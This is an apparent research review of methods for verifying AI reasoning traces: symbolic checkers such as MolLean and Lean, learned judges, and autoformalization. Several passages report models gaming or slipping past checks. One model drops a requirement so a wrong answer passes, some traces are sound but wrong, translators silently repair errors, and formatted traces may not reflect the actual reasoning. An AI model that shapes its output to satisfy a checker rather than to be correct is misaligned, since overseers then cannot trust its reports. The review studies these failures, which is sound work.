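Li and Bian tested MolLean on 8,800 examples from 12 tasks, using the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.6-27B. They compared ordinary free reasoning with three ways of using the language. In the first, the model writes one complete trace. In the second, it can revise a rejected trace up to eight times, starting again from the original input each time. In the third, it submits one step at a time and sees each verdict before continuing. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the tasks.

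| Task | Free reasoning | One trace | Up to eight revisions | Interactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a molecule with given atom counts | 42.0 | 61.4 | 88.8 | 82.6 |
| Build a molecule with given functional groups | 25.6 | 38.8 | 41.8 | 37.2 |
| Add a group to a molecule | 55.8 | 93.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Predict the product of a reaction | 35.0 | 23.6 | 62.8 | 66.4 |
| Find starting materials (retrosynthesis) | 3.0 | 11.6 | 20.8 | 27.4 |
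| Produce a molecule from a description (ChEBI-20) | 18.1 | 25.3 | 33.1 | 23.5 |

Revision beat free reasoning on all 12 tasks, but the comparison was uneven. When reasoning freely, the model had only one attempt and a much shorter prompt, which lacked the numbered atoms that MolLean supplies when a task starts from an existing molecule.

Comparing the first trace with its revisions is fairer, because both start from the same text. In reaction prediction, revision corrected 207 wrong answers and made 11 right ones wrong. Some of that gain may come from the extra attempts, and Li and Bian did not test the model with the same number of retries but no feedback.

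Working interactively gave the best results on reactions, where each edit depends on the one before. Revising whole traces worked better for descriptions, perhaps because the model could abandon its plan and propose a different molecule.

The researchers also tried a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B. With revisions, its success rate at adding a group rose from 13.4% to 91.4%, but it solved none of the retrosynthesis problems with any method. Even with a checker to reject bad proposals, the model must be capable enough at chemistry to generate good ones.

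### Why sound traces can have wrong answers

On ChEBI-20, 79.0% of the traces were sound after revision, but only 33.1% of the answers were correct. The 3,300 examples divide as follows:

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sound trace | 1,075 | 1,533 |
| Unsound trace | 17 | 675 |

Almost all unsound traces had wrong answers, but so did 59% of the sound ones. The sound traces failed mainly because the checker tests a requirement in the description only if the model writes an assertion for it. When the instruction is to build a molecule with 25 carbon atoms, one assertion covers it, and 444 of the 467 sound traces in that task had correct answers. A ChEBI-20 description can mention a molecule's class, its parts and how it forms, and the model has to decide which assertions would capture all that.

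A model can even remove a requirement when it revises a trace. In one example, the description was of a salt made from phenylhydrazine and hydrogen chloride. The model's first trace proposed the correct salt and asserted that it contained one chlorine atom. The checker rejected the proposal because the salt's two ions are not bonded to each other, and MolLean required a single connected structure. The model then dropped both the chloride and the assertion about chlorine. The checker accepted the new trace, although its answer was wrong.

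In retrosynthesis, the gap between soundness and accuracy widened as the model made more revisions.

| Revisions allowed | Sound traces | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.4% | 11.6% |
| 2 | 57.4% | 20.4% |
| 8 | 88.2% | 20.8% |

Going from two revisions to eight produced 154 more sound traces out of 500, but only two more correct answers. After each rejection, the model receives the first failed step and the reason, such as a carbon atom with too many bonds. It can often fix that error without changing its choice of starting materials. The checker never sees the recorded answer. When a trace asserts that its edits lead to a particular structure, the model has proposed that structure itself, so a pass shows only that the edits produce it.

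The scoring may also exaggerate the gap. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the recorded set of starting materials, but chemists can often make a product in more than one way. Differences in definition matter too. When the task was to build a molecule with given functional groups, 97.6% of the traces were sound but only 41.8% met the benchmark's criteria. Li and Bian note that MolLean uses its own patterns for these groups, the same difficulty that arose with the amide in 2-pyridone.

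### What a required format costs

One objection to all these systems is that a required format could make the reasoning worse. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested this on math, science and logic questions by comparing free answers with answers in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. When the prompt requested a format, six open-weight models lost between 0.9 and 6.6 points of accuracy on average. When software also blocked any output that would break the format, they lost between 2.3 and 8.7 points. Three newer closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, did not lose accuracy on average when the prompt only requested a format.

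A more demanding format can reduce accuracy much more. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) required models to fill in a long JSON form with fields for known values, approach, steps and verification. On hard competition problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.7% with the form and 89.3% without it. The form lowered Haiku 4.5's score from 88.7% to 52.5%, mostly because about half of its answers reached the length limit. With four times the limit, it scored 84.0%. But GPT-4o-mini dropped from 62.3% to 34.3% without reaching the limit. A simple form with a single field for reasoning did not lower Haiku's score. Formats that require dependencies and rules for every step are closer to Fan's long form, so the small losses that Lee and colleagues measured may not apply to them.

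Researchers disagree about what causes the loss of accuracy. Lee and colleagues attribute most of it to requesting the format in the prompt. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that requesting JSON changed the accuracy of three models by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by between 1.2 points (Qwen3-8B) and 25.3 points (Llama-3.1-8B). Perrier's results also suggest that enforcement can be harmful, because a rigid grammar reduced accuracy from 69.8% to 48.9%. With Qwen3.6-27B, a single MolLean trace did worse than free reasoning on only one of the 12 tasks, reaction prediction. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, it did worse on two, including deleting a group from a molecule.

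Supporters of structured traces can reply that the model should reason freely first and fill in the form afterwards. When Lee and colleagues had the open-weight models do this in two passes, accuracy was significantly higher than with a single formatted pass in 42 of 72 comparisons and significantly lower in two. In Fan's tests, reasoning freely first recovered about 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's. Models that think before they answer get much of this benefit automatically.

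However, this produces two texts, and the checker reads only the second. The structured version may therefore have played no part in the model's reasoning. Lee and colleagues found that the length of a model's thinking depended mainly on the question, whatever the output format, and that at most 3% of the sentences in it mentioned formatting. This suggests that the models worked out their answers much as usual and then put them into the required format. Perrier compared the typed programs with GPT-5's ordinary written solutions. In 43% of the accepted cases, every operation in the program matched a line of the written solution, but in 19%, fewer than half did.

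A model can also achieve high coverage by declaring few steps. MolLean lets it propose an entire molecule in one step, and the prompt for building a molecule recommends this as the fastest method. In the 25-carbon task, one accepted trace has only two steps, which propose a chain and assert that it has 25 carbons. The checker decides both, so coverage of the declared steps is 100%, but the trace doesn't explain how the model arrived at the chain. The interactive version includes a warning to the model that "a paragraph is a paragraph the kernel cannot check", which discourages longer explanations.

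Li and Bian treat false chemistry and unfaithful explanations as separate problems, and MolLean addresses only the first. MolLean is useful to a chemist who wants to rely on the edits the model declares, because each one has been applied to a real molecular graph. Someone supervising the model may learn less from a trace of these edits than from the prose it replaced.

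## The case for learned judges: errors that pass every symbolic check

MolLean's checker accepted 2,608 traces for building molecules from descriptions, but 59% of them had wrong answers. People who favour learned judges would expect this. They argue that as models get better at calculating, the remaining errors are mostly wrong choices, such as using the wrong principle, overlooking a condition or proving something the problem didn't ask for. Rules about bonds, units or algebra don't cover these choices, so a model trained on the meaning of problems has to read the steps. On this view, symbolic checks are useful at most for filtering out easy errors first.

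Some of the best evidence for this comes from advanced mathematics. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models write proofs for 245 university-level problems and sorted the failures by type. GPT-5.5 made about a third as many reasoning errors, which include calculation mistakes, as the much weaker Intern-S2-Preview-35B (26 against 81). But it made almost as many strategy errors (41 against 48), in which a model misreads the problem or sets out to prove the wrong thing.

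### How a learned judge scores a step

A process reward model reads the problem and the steps so far, then gives the latest step a score between 0 and 1. Developers usually build one by training a language model on steps labelled correct or incorrect. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual sources of these labels and their problems. Human labels are expensive, and people often disagree about them. Labels from a stronger language model mostly reflect that model's judgement.

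Another method needs neither people nor a stronger model. A model continues the solution several times from the step in question, and the label is

q = continuations that reach the correct answer / all continuations

If five out of eight continuations from a step succeed, the step's label q is 0.625. The label measures how promising the step is, which is not quite the same as whether it is true. A false step gets a high label if the model usually corrects it later, and a true step in a very hard problem gets a low one.

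Researchers can also skip the training and prompt a general language model to read the trace and point out errors.

### Misstated rules in engineering solutions

Gull and colleagues tested symbolic checks and judges on EngTrace, whose 150 templates generate 2,250 engineering problems. Eleven models each attempted every problem once. The study's arithmetic check skips anything containing symbols, and about nine in ten of its flags are right. It flagged none of the 6,875 calculations it checked in the reference solutions.

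The share of correct answers with at least one flag ranged from 0.6% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to 23.2% for Qwen3-235B. The difference is partly because Qwen3-235B showed three times as many calculations that the check could read.

The researchers also planted 60 misstated rules in clean solutions without changing any digits. For example, a solution might find a Reynolds number of 1,500 for water in a pipe and conclude that the flow is laminar because the limit is 4,000. The conclusion is right, but the usual limit is about 2,300. The deterministic checks flagged none of the planted errors. Four language models acting as judges labelled at most about a third of them as errors, with no false alarms on the original steps. Judges can therefore catch some errors that these checks cannot.

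The same study gives a reason to doubt that wrong choices are the main problem. Experts marked 178 wrong steps in solutions with correct answers, and 175 were calculation slips. The arithmetic check and a judge together found 36% of the wrong steps, so nearly all the errors they missed must also have been slips. Software that could read more of the arithmetic would have helped more than better judgement. Experts also read 137 wrong answers from four models, and calculation errors were the most common type for every model. But these are exam-style problems with standard formulas, and conceptual errors were more common on the harder ones.

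The judge also raised many false alarms. In correct answers, only seven of its 15 flags marked real errors, and about three in four flags from the best process reward model were false. One cause is that errors are rare in correct answers. Suppose a judge flags 60% of wrong steps and 3% of correct ones. If 10% of the steps are wrong, its precision is 0.060 / (0.060 + 0.027), or 69%. If only 1% are wrong, it is 0.0060 / (0.0060 + 0.0297), or 17%. Putting a symbolic filter in front of a judge also lowers its precision, because the filter removes the common errors and leaves the judge with mostly correct steps.

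EngTrace also reports *milestone coverage*, which is different from a checker's coverage. It is the share of the reference solution's intermediate values that also appear in the model's solution, and a correct solution can score badly on it. In one problem, a model had to find the vorticity (the local spin) of a flow at a point. The reference solution calculates two derivatives, −1.3 and 2.6, and subtracts the first from the second to get 3.9. The model simplified the formula to 3x and calculated 3 × 1.3 = 3.9. Its answer was correct, but its milestone coverage was only a third because it stated just one of the three values.

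### Filtering for validity, then judging groundedness

Zi and colleagues use a program to check whether each step is valid and a judge to check whether it is grounded in the problem. The model writes each step as an operation from a fixed library, with its inputs, result and unit. The program runs the operation and rejects the step if the result is off by more than about one part in 100,000 or the units don't match. The judge scores only the steps that pass.

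To train the judge, the researchers needed steps that were valid but ungrounded. GPT-5.2 took a correct step and proposed a swap, replacing either the principle or one of the quantities. A replacement quantity had to have the same unit. A program then recalculated the result so that the altered step would pass the filter. The training set has 140,000 correct steps and 140,000 altered ones. For each pair, the judge's training penalty is

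max(0, 0.5 − (score of the correct step − score of the altered step))

The penalty is zero once the correct step scores at least 0.5 higher than the altered one.

In the researchers' example, the task is to find the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 3 m/s. The correct step computes ½ × 2 × 3² = 9 J. The altered step computes the momentum instead, 2 × 3 = 6 kg·m/s, and passes the filter because the multiplication and the unit are right. But the momentum p can also lead to the correct answer, since p²/(2m) = 36/4 = 9 J. Whether the altered step is an error depends on what the model does next, so training labels made this way can penalize an unusual but valid route.

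Zi and colleagues tested the judge on ProcessBench, a collection of maths solutions in which people marked the earliest wrong step. The F1 score combines the share of faulty solutions in which the judge finds that step with the share of correct solutions it accepts. (The figures below come from the paper's results table, and its text gives different ones for the two hardest sets.)

| Problems | Judge alone | Judge with symbolic filter |
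|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.6 | 83.0 |
| MATH | 73.7 | 77.5 |
| OlympiadBench | 62.6 | 68.9 |
| OmniMATH | 60.2 | 67.3 |
| Average | 68.8 | 74.2 |

The filter adds 5.4 points on average. Without it, the judge scored below the best earlier process reward model in the comparison, which reached 73.5. The filter also mattered when the judge guided a search for answers to problems from six maths test sets. With the judge alone, average accuracy was 47.8%, slightly below the 48.1% from taking the most common of eight answers. Adding the filter raised it to 51.5%. Much of the system's advantage therefore came from the filter, even though the researchers designed the judge for errors that no program can catch.

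However, the comparison may not isolate the filter's effect. The system with the filter also accepted more of the correct solutions, which a filter that only rejects steps cannot cause. The two versions probably differ in some other way, such as the score needed to pass.

The program also can't check every operation. It abstained on 4.2% of them in algebra and calculus problems, 26.1% in the 2024 AIME and 38.5% in geometry. In those cases, the judge has to assess both validity and groundedness.

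### Training judges on labels from a prover

Kamoi and colleagues use symbolic checkers to train a judge instead of filtering its input. In their method, FoVer, small models write solutions to logic puzzles and write formal proofs for grade-school maths answers. Z3 and Isabelle then label each step. The resulting judge can process ordinary prose, which neither checker can.

Each label records whether a step follows from the premises it cites. Suppose the premises are A, "if A then B" and "if B then C". A solution derives B correctly, then derives C from B and "if A then B". Z3 labels the last step incorrect because it cites the wrong premise, even though C follows from the three premises.

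Kamoi and colleagues trained two judges on 40,000 labelled steps, half of them wrong, and tested them on ProcessBench. They measured how often a judge gives a correct step a higher score than a wrong one, where guessing would give 50%. The judge based on Llama 3.1 8B improved from 67.4% to 77.3%, and the one based on Qwen 2.5 7B from 75.9% to 85.8%. The judges also got better at some tasks quite unlike the training data, such as working out when someone was free to visit an art show.

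The gains were smaller when the judges chose among seven solutions to a maths problem. Average accuracy rose from 53.0% to 54.7% with the Llama judge and from 64.8% to 66.2% with the Qwen judge.

Training on formal labels can also make a judge too strict. In one solution, a model divided 245 by 45 and wrote 5.44 instead of 5.444…, which didn't affect the answer. The trained judge lowered the step's score from 1.00 to 0.68. Zi and colleagues also object that a judge doesn't learn from FoVer's labels to detect when a physics formula uses the wrong variable.

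### Reading research proofs one piece at a time

Learned judges are most useful where formalization is hardest, as in new research. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that borrows the structure of a formal proof but keeps the text in English. A language model rewrites the proof as modules with no circular dependencies, each with its premises, its conclusion and an argument connecting them. A language model then checks each module separately, assuming its dependencies are correct, and another model call combines the reports into a verdict.

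Reading a module on its own makes some errors easier to see. In one olympiad solution, an early result was that a set cannot contain both a number d and its negative −d. A later lemma used this as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. The judge found the mismatch when it saw the lemma next to the exact statement the lemma relied on.

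Barkallah and colleagues tested the method on 16 proofs that AI systems had written for First Proof, a set of unpublished research problems. Mathematicians had found 24 errors in the proofs. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, the method found 66% of the errors with a flag precision of 77%. The same model reading the whole proof found 54%, or about three fewer errors, with a precision of 76%.

The researchers also collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected a mistake. Even after eight runs with the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the method missed about 40% of the known errors. It also flagged several passages per paper that the authors had not listed as wrong, though some of these may be real errors.

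*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) sets stricter requirements for the judge. For each step, a language model must write a more detailed argument and list the parts of the proof, other literature and basic facts it relies on. It can mark a step as verified only if it has a proof or a precise source for every outside result. To mark a step as flawed, it must identify a specific error, such as a false statement. Otherwise the step stays open, and the proof is eventually rejected if any steps remain open.

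Sun compared this with simpler methods on 21 proofs from an earlier round of First Proof, repeating each test three times. Rejecting an invalid proof counted only if the judge also found a faulty step.

| Method | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs rejected (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 reads the whole proof | 8.3 | 7.7 |
| Codex, an agent, reads the whole proof | 7.3 | 8 |
| Codex reads sentence by sentence | 9 | 9 |
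| Codex uses the strict method | 8 | 10 |

The strict method rejected every invalid proof, one more than reading sentence by sentence did. It also rejected one more valid proof, so both methods gave 18 correct verdicts. The strict method is an improvement if accepting an invalid proof is worse than rejecting a valid one.

The method's three false rejections came from unstated conventions. One proof divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix described as positive semi-definite, and the method rejected the division because the definition allows those entries to be zero. Specialists assume that such matrices have positive diagonals and rarely write it down. A proof checker like Lean would also have required that assumption to be stated.

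The problems had been public for some time, so models may have seen discussions of them. Sun discarded runs whose logs showed direct exposure. But Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly when simply asked to find flaws or gaps, and Sun suspects it had learned from online material about First Proof.

### How accurate frontier models are as judges

Test results for judges depend on which errors the test counts. *GPRM* (2026), a paper on another learned judge, explains that ProcessBench covers only the earliest error, while a second benchmark, PRMBench, covers every wrong step. Kong and colleagues argue that the earliest error in a proof is often a slip in notation, and the one that ruins the argument comes later. Their experts therefore read each proof to the end and separated fatal errors from those a small correction would fix.

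In this study, frontier models judged 888 proofs written by models. The last column of the table below counts a rejection only if the judge's explanation matched the experts' analysis.

| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
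| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

None of the 11 models tested rejected more than 56% of the invalid proofs for the right reason. The test is harder than everyday use because the researchers favoured plausible proofs that an earlier judge had been uncertain about. Newer models have come out since the test in July 2026.

Claude Opus 4.8 erred by accepting almost everything, while GPT-5.5 was often too strict. Of the 95 valid proofs that GPT-5.5 rejected, 94 had only harmless omissions or differences in wording or notation. *LemmaBench* (2026), which tests models on research-level lemmas, also reports that language models reject proofs for imprecision that people would ignore.

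A model that writes good proofs isn't necessarily good at judging them. Only two of GPT-5.5's own failed proofs had structural errors, such as an incomplete argument, but as a judge it missed 25 such errors. Among the models tested, better provers tended to reject more of the invalid proofs, but their overall scores as judges were not much better, partly because GPT-5.5 also rejected many valid ones.

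Specialized training helps learned judges assess proofs. Kong and colleagues trained Intern-S2-Preview-35B on about 2,000 expert annotations and a further 1,200 repaired proofs, rewarding it for correct explanations as well as correct verdicts. The model checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if it finds the proof valid every time. On 94 held-out proofs, it accepted 79.4% of the valid ones and rejected 85.0% of the invalid ones, compared with 63.2% and 80.0% for GPT-5.5. These figures don't measure whether the explanations were right. The training proofs also came from the benchmark's own problems, so the judge may do less well on other mathematics.

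### The reply from the symbolic side

Defenders of symbolic checking object that a learned judge gives no proof of its verdict, so the only way to confirm the verdict is to reread the argument. A judge can also be right by accident. GPT-5.5 gave a wrong or incomplete reason for about a quarter of the invalid proofs it rejected. Barkallah and colleagues recommend formalization where it is feasible, but they accept the lack of a guarantee when checking mathematics that current formal libraries can't express.

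The other objection is that a judge may share the mistakes of the model it checks, especially if both learned from similar text. In that case, asking the judge again doesn't help. In Sun's test, the three simpler methods accepted the same invalid proof in every trial. The proof made a false claim, in a rigorous-looking form, about mathematics that the model didn't know well. Similarly, when Barkallah and colleagues had GPT-5.5 read whole First Proof solutions several times, the extra readings found almost no new errors.

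Using judges from another developer may not solve this. Gull and colleagues tested for favouritism by removing the judge from the same model family as the solver, and the scores changed by at most 0.006. But every judge, regardless of family, accepted at least 90% of the incorrect steps it checked from the four stronger solvers. The judges' main weakness in that test was missing errors in all the solvers' solutions.

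Shared mistakes are harder to notice when researchers also use a judge to measure progress. If a model trains on rewards from one judge and a judge from the same family then grades it, both judges can overlook the same errors. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes this as a circular test. A symbolic checker can avoid the circularity for claims it can decide, but a program can check a misstated rule, like the one about laminar flow, only after somebody supplies the correct rule.

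## Does the formal statement say what the step said?

A symbolic checker's verdict applies to a reasoning trace only if the formal statement means the same as the sentence it translates. People who want every step proved accept the risk of a mistranslation. Domain tools and structured traces reduce that risk, and learned judges avoid it.

A mistranslation can cause a *false pass*, where a wrong step passes, or a *false failure*, where a correct step fails or stays unproved.

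### Ways to mistranslate a step

A formal statement that claims less than the step can let a wrong step pass, and one that claims more can make a correct step fail. For example, the earlier step from x² = 4x to x = 4 is valid only if x ≠ 0. If the translator wrongly adds that assumption, the step can pass when it should fail, and if the translator wrongly omits it, the step can fail when it should pass.

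| Error | Step in the trace | Formal statement | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker statement | The answer is 130 (it is really 129) | Some number above 125 equals 130 | False pass |
| Stronger statement | A function on an interval with zero slope everywhere is constant | The same, without "on an interval" | False failure |
| Contradictory assumptions | Any wrong claim | If x > 5 and x < 3, then the claim holds | False pass |
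| Silent repair | 2x + 3 = 17, so 2x = 16 | 2x + 3 = 17, so 2x = 14 | False pass |
| Misread term | Spending $3 out of $2 leaves $0 | 2 − 3 = 0, in natural numbers | False pass |
| Misread term | Subtracting 3 and adding it back changes nothing | n − 3 + 3 = n, in natural numbers | False failure |

The last two rows depend on Lean's convention for natural numbers, which start at 0. A subtraction that would go below 0 gives 0 instead, so 2 − 3 is 0 and 2 − 3 + 3 is 3.

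The first row is adapted from *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026). For a problem whose answer is 129, a translator wrote only that some number greater than 125 equals 129. That statement is true whatever the problem asks, and it would still be true with 130 in place of 129. A hand check in *Beyond Correctness* (2026) found another weak statement, which kept only one direction of an "if and only if".

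*Fyan* (2026) describes a statement that was too strong because it didn't require the region to be in one piece. The second row of the table fails for the same reason. A function that is 0 on one interval and 1 on a separate interval has zero slope everywhere but is not constant.

People make many of these mistakes too. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) lists errors such as reversing "if P then Q" or writing "some" for "all", and takes part of its list from a study of 604,000 wrong translations by students.

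Contradictory assumptions are much harder to spot in real mathematics than in the table. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, translated part of a US government reference work on mathematical functions into Lean. One entry concerns the points in the complex plane where a function called the Fresnel integral is zero, numbered by their distance from the origin. The Lean version numbered them by their real part instead. This is impossible because some of these points have real parts as close to 0 as you like, so there is no first one. The assumptions could therefore never all hold, and proving the theorem established nothing about the Fresnel integral. The proof compiled, and every language model judge accepted the translation.

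A mechanical test found the problem by replacing the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and running the proof again. If the proof still compiles, it doesn't depend on the conclusion, probably because the assumptions contradict each other.

### How often proved statements miss the meaning

*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge* examined 314 statements that a prover had proved. An automatic check found that 73.6% were true and not trivial, but only about 43% matched the problem, a rough figure based on one person's reading of 45 examples. In *FormalEvolve* (2026), a manual audit of 132 proved statements from undergraduate mathematics found that 93 matched the problem, 13 matched in part and 26 were badly wrong.

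These figures don't give the rate of false passes, because a step can be correct even when the theorem doesn't match it. Passing such a step is undeserved but does no harm.

### Keeping the connections between steps

A formal translation can get every line of a proof right without preserving how the lines depend on each other. In an example from *ProofFlow* (Cabral, Do and colleagues, 2025), a proof finds the fifth term of an arithmetic sequence whose first term is 5 and third term is 11. It derives 2d = 6, then the common difference d = 3, and then the fifth term, 5 + 4 × 3 = 17. A prover that could use any earlier line went back to the given terms and never used d = 3. Its proof shows that the answer is 17 but doesn't test whether the answer follows from the lines the original proof relied on.

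ProofFlow prevents this by first having a language model draw a graph of which steps depend on which. Each step then becomes a separate Lean lemma whose only assumptions are the steps it depends on in the graph. Cabral and colleagues score the result with

ProofScore = (1/n) Σ fᵢ · cᵢ · sᵢ

where n is the number of steps. For step i, fᵢ is a language model's rating from 0 to 1 of how well the Lean statement matches the English. The value of cᵢ is 1 if the Lean code compiles, and sᵢ is 1 if the step uses the right earlier steps. Both are otherwise 0. If a proof has four steps with ratings of 1, 0.8, 1 and 0.5, and the third doesn't compile, it scores (1 + 0.8 + 0 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.575.

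On 184 undergraduate problems, ProofFlow scored 0.545 with the enforced graph and 0.417 without it. Translating the whole proof at once scored 0.123, and translating it step by step in the style of StepProof scored 0.072. Some of the difference between ProofFlow's two scores follows from the definition of the score, because enforcing the graph sets every sᵢ to 1. The scoring is also harsh on whole-proof translation, since a single compilation error reduces the score to zero.

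Almost 94% of the Lean statements compiled, but 38.9% of the steps failed at the translation stage, so roughly a third of all steps compiled without matching the English well enough. The prover failed on only 5.6% of the steps, so a better prover would have helped little.

The prover proved the opposite of the statement for another 2.2% of steps. One of these was a real mistake in the benchmark, an algebraic identity whose left side is three times its right side. In another, the words "we get" came before an equation that holds only when r = 1, but the translation stated the equation for every r.

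### Translators that correct the mistakes

Silent repair is the most damaging of these errors for anyone checking a trace, because it removes the mistake before the checker runs. Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, measured how often it happens. They took school and competition problems with written solutions and made 2,637 altered versions, each with one change: a different number, a reversed symbol (such as ≤ to ≥), or a step with its reasoning deleted but its conclusion kept. Seven models then translated the altered texts into Lean. A good translation would keep the wrong number and leave the unsupported conclusion unproved.

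The table shows how often four of the models did this when the change was in the proof, on problems from the miniF2F collection. ProofBridge is a small model trained to translate proofs.

| Model | Kept the changed number | Kept the changed symbol | Left the gap open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1% | 8.3% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 8.3% | 7.9% | 25.0% |
| ProofFlow | 32.6% | 27.0% | 28.6% |
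| ProofBridge | 39.4% | 44.9% | 13.6% |

In nearly all the other cases counted here, the model restored the original. For example, given the line "Rewrite 4 as 5²", ProofBridge wrote 4 = 2². The percentages exclude outputs that lacked the changed item, often because a single automatic tactic had replaced the whole argument. Models kept more of the changes made to the problem statement. ProofBridge kept 78.6% of the changed numbers there, and Gemini kept 22.8%.

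The setup encouraged repair because Gui and colleagues asked for Lean code that compiles, which a false line usually prevents, and showed the models the rest of the proof. Telling the models to preserve errors might lead to far fewer repairs. Gui and colleagues also counted a repair whether or not Lean accepted the result, so their repair rates are not rates of false passes. But Safe's translator also works from the problem and the solution so far, and nobody has shown that it doesn't repair steps in the same way.

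Paraphrasing correct proofs without changing the mathematics also affected the results. The share that DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B translated and proved correctly ranged from 1.2% to 12.7%. For Gemini, it ranged from 17.2% to 22.5%.

### Two translations of the same step

*SymDiag* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a second translation to tell bad reasoning from bad translation. A language model translates each trace into Prolog, a programming language of facts and rules, once directly and once after restating each step more strictly to bring out hidden assumptions. If the two versions disagree about what a step claims, or if a failure disappears after a harmless change such as renaming a variable, *SymDiag* attributes the problem to the translation. Otherwise, a solver tests whether the step follows from what came before.

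On 240 traces that people had audited, SymDiag separated sound traces from flawed ones with an F1 score of 70.7, the highest of the methods compared. Removing the comparison of the two versions lowered the score substantially. With three rounds of feedback, the rate of translation errors fell from 20.1% to nearly zero, and the share of traces that passed rose from 53.4% to 81.4%.

That fall doesn't show that fewer translations have the wrong meaning, because the count includes only Prolog code with faulty syntax as a "translation error". The same model writes both versions, so it can misread a sentence the same way twice. A trace also passes if all its steps pass in either approved version, which gives a wrong translation two chances to pass.

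### The same words in a different logic

*Conflict-Aware Fusion* (Bao, Fu and Witbrock, 2025) used a fixed program instead of a language model to translate 187 questions about small sets of facts and rules into Lean, so no disagreement could come from a language model's translation errors.

| Benchmark's answer | Questions | Lean agreed |
|---|---|---|
| True | 105 | 104 (99.0%) |
| False | 82 | 30 (36.6%) |

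The benchmark makes a *closed-world* assumption, so anything that does not follow from the facts counts as false. People read a train timetable this way when they conclude that there is no 9:15 train because none is listed. Lean does not make this assumption, so showing in Lean that a claim is false requires a proof of its negation, which missing information can't provide.

The difference was greatest where the researchers had deleted a rule that a conclusion depended on. The benchmark counts such a conclusion as false, but Lean can neither prove nor refute it, and Lean's results matched none of the 20 "false" answers. In another group, the facts contradicted each other, and Lean's results matched 18 of 30 answers. Those matches mean little, because Lean can prove both a claim and its opposite from contradictory facts.

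Bao and colleagues use Lean only to confirm true answers. To confirm false ones, they use a simpler program that applies every rule until nothing new follows. This works for puzzles in which every question uses the closed-world assumption. A legal argument can use that assumption in one sentence and drop it in the next, as with the farm worker's tax question, so a translator has to notice each switch.

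### Who checks the translation?

Translating the formal statement back into English and comparing it with the original, as HERMES does, means trusting two or three models instead of one, which helps when they make different mistakes. The statement about the Fresnel integral passed this test even though one company's model translated it back and another company's model compared the two versions.

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) formalizes the English a second time and uses a solver to test whether the two formal versions are equivalent. Rules that failed this test had drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as far from their original meaning as rules that passed, so a failure is some evidence of drift. The solver compares the two formal versions exactly, but it doesn't compare either one with the original English. If "most patients" becomes "all patients" in the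 first translation and stays that way, the two versions match and the test misses the error.

Comparing two independent translations has the same limit. The survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) describes a version in which the solver finds a situation where the two formulas disagree, and a language model decides which formula fits the text. This at least gives the model a concrete case to judge. The survey calls checking the meaning of a translation "an open challenge".

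Mei and Douglas add two tests that don't use a language model. One is the placeholder test, and the other substitutes numbers into a statement and checks whether it holds. The table compares single judges with their combined method, which includes these tests and language model judges. The first figure is the share of accepted statements that were wrong, and the figure in brackets is the share of correct statements that the method flagged.

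| Method | Special functions | Graduate problems | Undergraduate problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.0% (12.1%) | 9.2% (3.3%) | 21.4% (0.6%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 15.7% (17.6%) | 4.4% (11.4%) | 14.8% (8.0%) |
| Combined | 4.8% (45.1%) | 1.9% (38.4%) | 9.2% (14.7%) |

The combined method let through the fewest errors but flagged up to 45% of the correct statements. The error rates also depend on how many of the statements being checked are wrong. In the special functions set, 61% were wrong, including some with deliberate errors. If a translator made mistakes only 10% of the time and GPT-5.5 judged as well as it did here, about 1.3% of the accepted statements would be wrong.

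The numerical test also found 41 defective statements among the graduate problems that the dataset had labelled correct. Most were accurate translations of false mathematics, which is ideal for checking a trace because the translation preserves the error and the test exposes it. But the test can't handle every statement, and it can miss one that covers too few cases.

The remaining option is for people to read the statements and leave the proofs to Lean. This suits a famous theorem better than the tens of thousands of statements that Safe produced. Reviewers also disagree about what counts as a match. *Fyan* rechecked 150 statements labelled as matching in one benchmark and rejected 56 of them. *SemantEq* (2026) changed 102 labels in another benchmark from equivalent to non-equivalent. Both used different criteria from the original labellers, which explains some of the changes. The labels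 matter because developers use them to measure automatic judges. *Sage* (2026) reports that its model-based check agrees with the original labels on these two benchmarks 85.7% and 88.8% of the time, but some of the disagreements may be the labellers' mistakes.

Krippendorf and colleagues suggest that reuse can also give people reason to trust a definition. If dozens of later theorems rely on a definition of energy and all come out as physicists expect, the definition is probably right. They add that an AI reviewer reduces the work, but people then have to trust the reviewer. Reuse helps with shared definitions in a library, but does little for a statement that a translator writes for one line of one trace and nobody uses again.

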